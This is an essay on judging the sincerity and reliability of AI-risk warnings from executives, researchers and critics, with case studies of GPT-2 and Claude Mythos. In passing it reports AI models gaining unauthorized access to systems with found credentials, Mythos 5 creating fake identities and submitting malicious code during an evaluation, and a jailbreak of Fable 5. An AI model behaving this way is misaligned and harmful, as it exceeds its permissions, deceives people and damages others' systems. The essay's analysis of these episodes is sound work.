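An executive who tells an interviewer that AI might kill everyone, or that there is nothing to fear, loses nothing if he doesn't believe it. But a researcher who resigns over the danger gives up a salary, and a company that misleads its shareholders can end up in court. Listeners reasonably take resignations and statements to shareholders more seriously, though it takes some care to say what they are evidence of.

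### Cheap talk, costly signals and admissions

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether it is true or false. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when speaker and listener want different things. Suppose that a risk is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The speaker knows where it lies, and the listener takes precautions to match what he believes. The speaker always wants the precautions to be 0.1 higher than the facts warrant. He can't credibly give an exact figure, because the listener knows that the speaker would add 0.1 if exact figures were taken at face value.

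On a scale from 0 to 1, a speaker who wants precautions 0.1 higher than the facts warrant can still credibly say "low" for any risk below 0.3 and "high" for any risk above it. The listener then sets precautions at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the speaker knows the risk is 0.2, he wants precautions of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. But if he wants precautions at least 0.25 higher than the facts warrant, nothing he says conveys any information.

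A speaker with a stake in the debate can sometimes convey that a risk is high, but not exactly how high. According to Nolan, Amodei puts his p(doom), the probability he gives to AI destroying humanity, between 10% and 25%. A listener who suspects that Amodei has some reason to skew the figure can still take it to mean that he is worried, but shouldn't make much of the difference between his range and someone else's 8%.

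A costly signal is an act whose burden would deter anyone who did not believe what it conveys. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of education, which can reveal ability to employers if able people find it easier to get a degree. In a simpler case, a warranty on a used car might cost the seller $100 in repairs if the car is sound and $2,000 if it is bad. If buyers will pay $1,000 extra for a car with a warranty, only the seller of the sound car gains by offering one. The expense has to differ between the two sellers for the signal to work. Burning $500 in front of the buyer would not distinguish them, because both would lose the same amount.

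By this standard, even a long essay does little to show that its writer is sincere. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning of nearly 20,000 words, which The Irish Times summarized in *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). The essay sets out several kinds of risk and rejects "doomerism," by which he means treating doom as inevitable or thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. Writing it must have taken a lot of work, but it would have taken just as much if he hadn't believed what he wrote.

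Courts have long given special treatment to admissions that hurt the speaker. US federal courts normally exclude secondhand reports of out-of-court statements, but they make an exception for a statement against interest. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must have been so damaging to his finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. If a party offers a statement admitting a crime in a criminal trial, the court also requires corroboration.

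*'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 of equity and says that AI companies are tremendously overvalued. Anyone he persuades will offer less for shares like his, so it is easy to believe that he means it.

It is harder to tell whether warnings of AI risk serve the speaker's interests. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said that the people building AI "admit" it could threaten humanity's future. The word "admit" implies that the warning hurts the companies. The same article mentions skeptics who see such warnings as an attempt to make the products look all-powerful, which implies that the warnings help. Which view is right depends on how an executive's warning affects his business. Nobody has measured this well, and the same is true of whether fear attracts investment.

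### Interests on both sides

Executives are not the only people with something to gain. Most groups that take part in the debate could benefit from warning or from reassuring:

| Speaker | Possible gain from warning | Possible gain from reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | A powerful-looking product, a name for responsibility, rules that burden small rivals | Calm customers, lighter regulation, permission to build data centers |
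| Chip maker | Orders from governments afraid of falling behind | No pause in AI development to cut demand |
| Investor | A higher price for companies known for safety | A higher price for companies that might face restrictions |
| Rival firm | Restrictions on whoever is ahead | Freedom to catch up |
| Academic | Grants for safety research, invitations to speak | Defense of a life's work or of a competing method |
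| Campaigner | Donations and influence for groups that fear extinction | Donations and influence for groups that want faster growth or focus on present harms |
| Author | Book sales | Book sales |
| Official | New powers, public attention | Local investment, support from industry |

Some people who are paid to find fault with AI companies may need those companies to do well on the stock market. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies' share sales. On the other side of the debate, LeCun left Meta to start a company that is pursuing an alternative to language models, and he stands to gain if investors decide that language models are a dead end. Marcus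 thinks the people warning of extinction may have raised close to a billion dollars, but his own reputation would suffer if language models soon led to superintelligence, because he has spent years arguing in public that they are overrated.

Speakers' careers and friendships may influence them more than money does. A researcher who has spent thirty years building AI has a reason to believe the work was worth doing, and one who left a good career to work on AI safety has a reason to believe the danger justified leaving. Both have friends and colleagues who would be disappointed if they changed their minds. These pressures can influence people who are honestly saying what they believe.

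Research on cancer drugs suggests how much financial interests can bias even sincere work. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues in the Journal of the American Medical Association, which compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs by who had paid for them. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those funded by pharmaceutical companies. If the two groups were studying similar drugs, company funding reduced the rate of unfavorable conclusions by about seven-eighths.

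That is a large effect, but it need not come from dishonesty, or even from bias among the researchers. Companies may fund studies of the drugs that look most promising, and may leave disappointing results unpublished. Something similar probably happens in AI. People who think building advanced AI is indefensible are unlikely to apply for jobs at AI companies, and people who think AI risk is nonsense are unlikely to join those companies' safety teams. Each group's opinions can be sincere even though its members were partly selected for holding them.

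Goldman says that a layperson with no other basis for choosing between two experts should trust the one without a known bias. He adds that both experts often have interests that compromise them, and that the layperson learns from the difference between them. *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, describes ordinary situations, such as seeing a doctor, hiring a lawyer or getting a car repaired, in which an expert knows far more than the listener and has interests that don't quite match the listener's. Almost every prominent speaker in the AI debate has an interest of some kind, so pointing one out doesn't distinguish a speaker from the people who disagree with him.

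### Lobbying and promises

A company's private lobbying is often better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's public statements, because in private the company is not trying to impress the public and may have to live with the result. In June 2023 Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before, arguing that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. When the documents came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world and calling for AI regulation. The documents suggest that OpenAI was less eager for regulation than he sounded. They are weaker evidence about whether he feared human extinction, since the high-risk category mainly covered uses such as hiring and credit.

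A public policy proposal is stronger evidence of a company's motives than an interview, but weaker evidence than its private lobbying. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require the largest developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and publish the findings. The developers would answer to a government agency with the power to act on those findings. These rules would bind Anthropic, so supporting them could be expensive. But Anthropic faces that expense only once a legislature takes up the rules, and what its lobbyists do then will be more informative than the framework itself.

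Promises have the same weakness, because a promise is good evidence of sincerity only if breaking it hurts the speaker. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pausing development if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In the third version of the policy, it attributed the change to a "collective action problem", saying that the overall risk depends on several developers and one company's restraint can't control it.

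A company that never meant to pause would drop its promise to do so as soon as keeping it looked expensive. A company that did mean it might also drop the promise after concluding that its rivals would continue anyway. Unlike the second explanation, the first seems to me to need no special assumptions.

The change counts somewhat against Anthropic's sincerity and certainly makes its future promises less credible, but it is not evidence that the danger has shrunk. Anthropic did not cite reduced danger as its reason. According to Webull's summary of its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low."

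### Resignations

People give up more by leaving a job than by giving an interview, but how much more depends on the person. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away but was now revising that estimate, and that he put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton was 75 and had already made his career, so he gave up little money. He probably gave up more in pride, since he was telling the world that the work he was famous for might end in disaster.

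Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed refusing would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity away, but his refusal is just as strong evidence of his sincerity because he expected to lose the equity at the time.

Coxon's case is more mixed. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay six months before they own any of their stock. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Someone who cared mainly about money could have waited two months and published the same warning as a shareholder. But Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. He may profit if warnings make AI companies look valuable, but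 he will probably lose money if they lead to the temporary ban on improving AI models that he said might be necessary.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, a concession that somebody inventing a scandal would be unlikely to make. He said he was concerned about what the pressure to race would do later.

Critics attacked Coxon's motives anyway. An opinion article in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called his resignation "an op" on Anthropic's behalf, meant to bring in rules that would eliminate the company's competitors. The article cited his short time at Anthropic and his remaining equity. It also noted that officers of three nonprofits that want to restrict AI had shared his post within 15 minutes, and that all three groups or their affiliates had received money on the advice of a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, a major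 Anthropic investor. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with any third party. Marcus objects that some attackers spread false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and says it was absurd to call him entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

Sincere people often warn their allies in advance, so quick support from friendly groups isn't suspicious in itself. Anyone who holds the theory also has to explain why Anthropic would stage such a thing shortly before selling shares, which The Daily Wire itself says looks like self-sabotage. Despite its accusations, the article says that people should take the concerns seriously, even if someone raised them for bad reasons.

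Several of Coxon's former colleagues backed him up. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Hubinger added that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about systems that improve themselves. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." The Daily Wire thought this agreement made the plot look more plausible, but people who simply agreed with Coxon would have written the same posts. The posts do support his claim about what people at the company believe, because their writers are some of the people he was describing.

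The size of Coxon's audience is not further evidence that his warning is true. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views, with a nearly identical one from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, that drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since many Americans were already angry about data centers by September 2026. A false warning could have spread for the same reason.

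Suppose a speaker's resignation removes all doubt about his honesty. How much his warning should change a listener's mind then depends on how reliable his judgment is. If people in his position are right about AI risk 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a listener who started at 10% should move to about 14%. The figure would be the same if the speaker had given up ten times as much money, because the sacrifice is evidence that he means what he says, not that insiders are good at judging the chance of extinction.

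### Warnings to shareholders

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus looks like stronger testimony than any interview. The State of AI, a small news site, argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years. Now the company would have to describe the risk in a document that its officers and directors signed and four of the world's largest banks underwrote. US law lets investors sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits important facts.

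This liability falls mostly on companies that understate risks. A company that told investors its technology was harmless, while its own staff feared otherwise, would expose itself to a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit gives lawyers no reason to omit a remote danger from a filing's list of risks, and regulators don't correct the list for exaggeration. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

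Many news reports emphasized the length of the warnings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But the second-highest count in that comparison, 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Hardly anyone expects quantum computers to exterminate humanity, so a long list of risks is not good evidence that a company expects its product to do so.

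Most of the risks listed in Anthropic's IPO filing concern harm to the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, read the filing closely and thought it played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the filing slightly weakens the hype argument, because a company that believed talk of extinction attracted investors would have had good reason to dwell on it there.

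The statements of fact in the filing deserve more weight than the warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In one incident, as Mills describes it, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and got into a person's private information. The company also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors could sue over either statement if it was false, so the risk of a lawsuit is as much a reason to believe the reassuring statement as the alarming one. Neither statement is about extinction, but other people can investigate the events described in both.

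### If they fear it, why build it?

Many people think AI companies' own behavior refutes their warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives the obvious response to a company that predicts vastly more powerful systems: "Then why are you racing to build it?" On this view, Amodei would stop if he really thought there was a 10% to 25% chance that AI would destroy humanity.

The usual reply is that stopping wouldn't help. Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they stay in the race and 22% if they leave, because a less careful competitor would take their place. They can fear the technology and still conclude that they should build it. An Anthropic employee quoted in The Daily Wire lists this thinking and commercial incentives among the reasons companies keep building, and says that many developers desperately want to slow down.

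The reply shows that the fear and the behavior are compatible, but the 20% and 22% are very convenient for the people who believe them. Every company in the race can believe it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Anthropic also has a financial incentive to push ahead. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company tells investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

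An AI company would probably keep building whether or not its leaders were frightened, so its decision to build is poor evidence of what they believe. Even if that decision does count against their sincerity, it only weakens their warnings and is no evidence that the technology is safe. People who accuse the companies of gambling with everyone's lives have a serious moral complaint, and it is most serious if the danger is real.

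A company's conduct would be more informative if competition no longer gave it an excuse. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but says the rest of its plan for slowing AI development must apply to the whole industry. If its rivals accept enforceable limits and Anthropic then refuses them, it will need a reason other than competition.

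## Claims that could be checked: two models called too dangerous to release

Listeners study a company's motives and conduct because they usually can't check its warnings. There have been two exceptions. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each company named the harm it feared and later gave outsiders enough access to compare the warning with the facts. Critics called both warnings publicity.

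### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. The company released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. It did not include the phrase "too dangerous to release." OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today," and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

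*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes the reaction of academic language researchers the next day as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it and several outside partners looked for signs of harm. Their findings on what the model could do supported the warning. By August, OpenAI had reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

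In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the GPT-2 release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found people discussing misuse in online forums but little sign that they had the skill to carry it out. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion, and they concluded that threats from less skilled users were less immediate than OpenAI had believed. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

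So OpenAI was right about the model's abilities and mostly wrong about how soon people would abuse them. But OpenAI could not see what governments or organized criminals were doing, and for nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so we don't know what would have happened if it had released everything in February. Still, more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, so OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model was not the only thing preventing a flood of fake news.

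Critics still cite GPT-2 because OpenAI withheld it as a danger to the public, then published it nine months later without any obvious disaster. They less often mention that OpenAI said in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent. People now use much better models to write spam and fake articles. The episode is a good reason to doubt a company's warning that harm is imminent, but not its account of what its model can do.

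### Mythos and the people who dismissed it

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that other developers would soon have similar models and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

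About fifty organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access to repair their own software. Anthropic offered them and others up to $100 million of free use, after which they would have to pay. Anthropic therefore stood to gain if software companies were frightened. Three of its co-founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement while working at OpenAI.

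LeCun dismissed the matter within two days, posting "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" on April 9, NewsX reported. According to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, he was responding to a claim by the security company AISLE that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

The following week, the computer scientist Cal Newport gave a longer argument in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that researchers had been using language models to attack software since at least 2024, and that Anthropic had already credited its previous model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 vulnerabilities. On one security benchmark, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%, which he considered solid but incremental progress. He recommended discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone could verify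 them independently.

Sam Altman followed on April 21, saying on the podcast Core Memory that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that." Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes his comparison with a company that builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million. He conceded in the same answer that there would be legitimate safety concerns.

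### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

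The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation. A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had come out in the meantime, completed the first in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results. It also reports that both models substantially exceeded the trend AISI had estimated in February, when it found that the length of security task a model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months.

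Epoch AI, a research group with no model to sell, published the broadest review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measured skill at exploiting known flaws. It estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at discovering new flaws, because the companies using it were also spending far more on the search. When Mythos examined curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already checked extensively, it found one minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws remained unclear.

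### The dispute over Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported the most striking result from outside Anthropic. On April 21, it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that the new Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had produced 22 fixes in Firefox 148. That spring, the security researcher Bruce Schneier told an interviewer that the fear around Mythos was mostly "marketing hype" (Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*), but he called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

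The security blog post *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, from flyingpenguin, doubted the number, noting that only three entries in Mozilla's official list of fixes credited Claude. Mozilla's engineers explained in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, and that three group entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, including the 271. The three entries credited to Claude were for other bugs, which Anthropic had reported a couple of months earlier.

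Three was therefore the wrong count, but the blogger had a better point about the 22. That figure counted separate entries on the official list, which according to the blogger came from 112 confirmed bug reports. Mythos found about 12 times as many bugs as Opus 4.6 if the Opus total is 22, but about 2.4 times as many if it is 112. Anthropic later publicized the larger ratio.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even a high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over someone's browser, because an attacker has to get through several layers of protection. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found; the model's advantage was how many it found and how quickly.

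Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the April bugs, and Mozilla found another 111 itself using methods including Mythos, other models and older techniques.

Some of this increase came from Mozilla's own work. Its engineers credit both better models and their own software, which directs a model to one part of the browser at a time and tests whether each suspected bug is real. They built it before they had Mythos and found many serious bugs by running it with Opus 4.6. More than 100 people then contributed code to the effort. Separating the new model's contribution from Mozilla's would require running the finished software with each model on the same budget, and Mozilla did not report such a comparison.

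AISLE's argument about cheaper models is weaker than it sounded on social media. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Newport's essay, AISLE acknowledged that it had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, which makes a flaw much easier to find. AISLE replied that good software can similarly narrow down where a model has to look. That is plausible given Mozilla's experience, but AISLE's experiment did not test that step. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because he separately cited the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who was only repeating AISLE's result.

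### Who was right about what

Anthropic's claim about thousands of serious vulnerabilities has held up fairly well. By May 22, six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's progress report on Project Glasswing, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. More than a third were either not real or less serious than Mythos had rated them, but that sample alone contained over a thousand serious flaws.

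The company was also right that its lead would be short. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on June 22, and that it scored 85.6% on one benchmark, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's prediction of severe consequences is harder to judge. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The sequence looks much like GPT-2's, except that Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 had new ones meant to block help with hacking. Its release therefore can't show how much damage the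 model would have done without them.

LeCun's charge of "BS" does not fit the results from AISI or Epoch AI. If he meant only that cheaper models could find many of the same flaws, he may have been partly right. Newport was right that the ability was not new and that some of the press coverage was overwrought. He was probably wrong to suggest that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks, since it completed an attack that no earlier model had. Epoch AI also considered the benchmark he relied on nearly saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for it to separate them well. Newport's advice to wait for verification was sensible, but following it would have meant having no opinion about Mythos for a week or two, rather than believing that Anthropic was wrong.

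The tests don't refute Altman's accusation, which was about motive. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the attention and gained customers from it. But on May 7, sixteen days after the podcast, OpenAI opened its own GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Either OpenAI also thought the danger was real, or it also saw a commercial advantage in restricting access, and both explanations could apply to both companies.

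A claim can serve the speaker and still be largely correct, as Anthropic's claim about its model's skill was. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 had similar reasons to seek attention, and some of the same people were involved. Little of the early misuse OpenAI feared took place, but outsiders confirmed much of what Anthropic had said. Someone who knew only the companies' motives would have had to trust both warnings equally. The critics' motives would not have helped either, since Altman and LeCun both had competing businesses but only LeCun rejected Anthropic's claim outright.

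Asking what kind of claim each company was making would have been more useful. Both were mostly right about what their models had already done in tests. OpenAI did worse at predicting what other people would do with GPT-2, and Anthropic's comparable prediction is still unsettled. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a company would know its own test results better than strangers' intentions.

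### What can be tested before a catastrophe

Anthropic's accuracy about Mythos is a reason to take its future reports of test results seriously, but it is little evidence that the company can predict whether AI will cause human extinction. A model that can break into a weakly defended network might help criminals without ever escaping human control.

Still, the usual argument for extinction has several parts, and people can test some of them in advance:

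| Part of the argument | What people can test now | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do enormous damage | Skill at hacking, biology and long tasks without supervision | How fast the skills will grow, and how well they work against real defenses |
| AI will act against people's wishes | Whether present models deceive people or break rules | How much more capable models will behave |
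| People will be unable to stop it | Whether present safeguards and monitoring hold up | Whether they would hold against a system more capable than its testers |
| The result will be extinction | Nothing directly | Whether it happens |

Such tests are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behavior, meaning conduct the company did not want, such as deception. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in July, during an evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to the software site GitHub.

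Outside testers in a bug bounty program had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's restrictions. Mike Masnick recounts on the blog Techdirt that within days of the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic shut off access. Anthropic later restored access.

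Forecasts of human extinction are hard to check, because nobody can run a trial and nobody would be left to confirm a forecast that came true. Survival would be evidence against such a forecast, but only weak evidence if the forecast gave extinction a low probability. Suppose a listener is evenly divided between the theory that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, about the figure that Hubinger gave as a minimum, and the theory that it has no chance. Survival has a probability of 0.9 under the first theory and 1 under the second, so if everyone is alive after ten years, the listener's belief in the first theory should fall from 50% to about 47%. If the first theory had put the chance of extinction at 90%, belief in it should fall to about 9%.

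## Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its dangers

Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves warn of extinction. He mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Ball, who reports the remark, objects that cognitive scientists despair at what Hinton says about machine consciousness.

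The prize is excellent evidence that Hinton is an expert on neural networks in Goldman's objective sense, meaning that he knows many truths about them and isn't merely famous. Whether he is also an expert on human extinction is a separate question. Goldman requires experts to meet a minimum standard, so if nearly everyone is wrong about a subject, someone slightly less wrong than the rest is still not an expert on it.

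Goldman also separates the main questions in a field from questions about the state of the evidence. Someone may know every argument about whether AI will cause human extinction, and who rejects which, without knowing whether it will. Goldman is willing to call that person an expert in a weak sense. AI risk has plenty of these experts, but it may have none in the strong sense, meaning people who know the answers to the main questions.

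### One risk, several kinds of expert

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on at least five questions, and the people who know most about one of them may know little about another.

| Question | Who has relevant experience | When they find out if they were right |
|---|---|---|
| What do current systems do? | Engineers and testers who run them | Hours or days |
| How fast will the systems improve? | AI researchers, technology forecasters | Months or years |
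| Can developers make them behave? | Alignment researchers, security engineers | Soon for present models, not for much more capable ones |
| How would governments, companies and armies respond? | Political scientists, historians, officials | Years, and conditions rarely repeat |
| Would people survive? | Specialists in epidemics, nuclear war or food supply, each for a part | Possibly never |

Experts disagree even on the first three questions. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked computer security specialists about the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests. Coxon and Hubinger saw the incidents as early signs of a possible catastrophe, but Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits saw them as security incidents and thought better security practice was the more attainable place to start. He declined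 to predict the future and readily admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable, saying that if 10,000 agents work together, at a certain point they "will figure out a way."

Expertise on one part of the argument for AI risk can have a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose a listener thinks extinction requires four things in sequence: AI becomes powerful enough (50%), its developers fail to control it (30%), institutions fail to contain the damage (50%), and nobody survives (20%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.5%. If an engineer who has seen unreleased models persuades the listener to raise the first figure to 90%, the estimate rises to 2.7%. If the listener instead leaves the first figure at 50% and raises the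 last to 80%, a guess that nobody is qualified to make, the estimate rises to 6%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore still give very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

### When experience produces good judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an experienced person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

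Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognize an infection in a premature baby before blood tests confirm it, because infected babies tend to show the same subtle signs and the nurse soon learns whether she was right. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't meet the conditions, however long they have been doing it. They may feel just as sure as the nurse, but Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The two also pointed out that a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts but poor at noticing fraud.

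An AI researcher predicts that a change will improve a model, runs the experiment, and finds out within days or weeks whether she was right. After hundreds of these experiments, her hunch about the next one deserves some weight. She gets no such feedback on her predictions about extinction, because AI has never caused one, the systems that might cause one would differ from any she has worked with, and she can't test the prediction repeatedly. LeCun's lack of worry is equally untested, because his decades of feedback have been about how neural networks learn.

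Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but people can also reason about things they have never seen. Engineers can calculate the load at which a new bridge would collapse because their theory has passed many tests on other structures. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system more capable than its makers would behave.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

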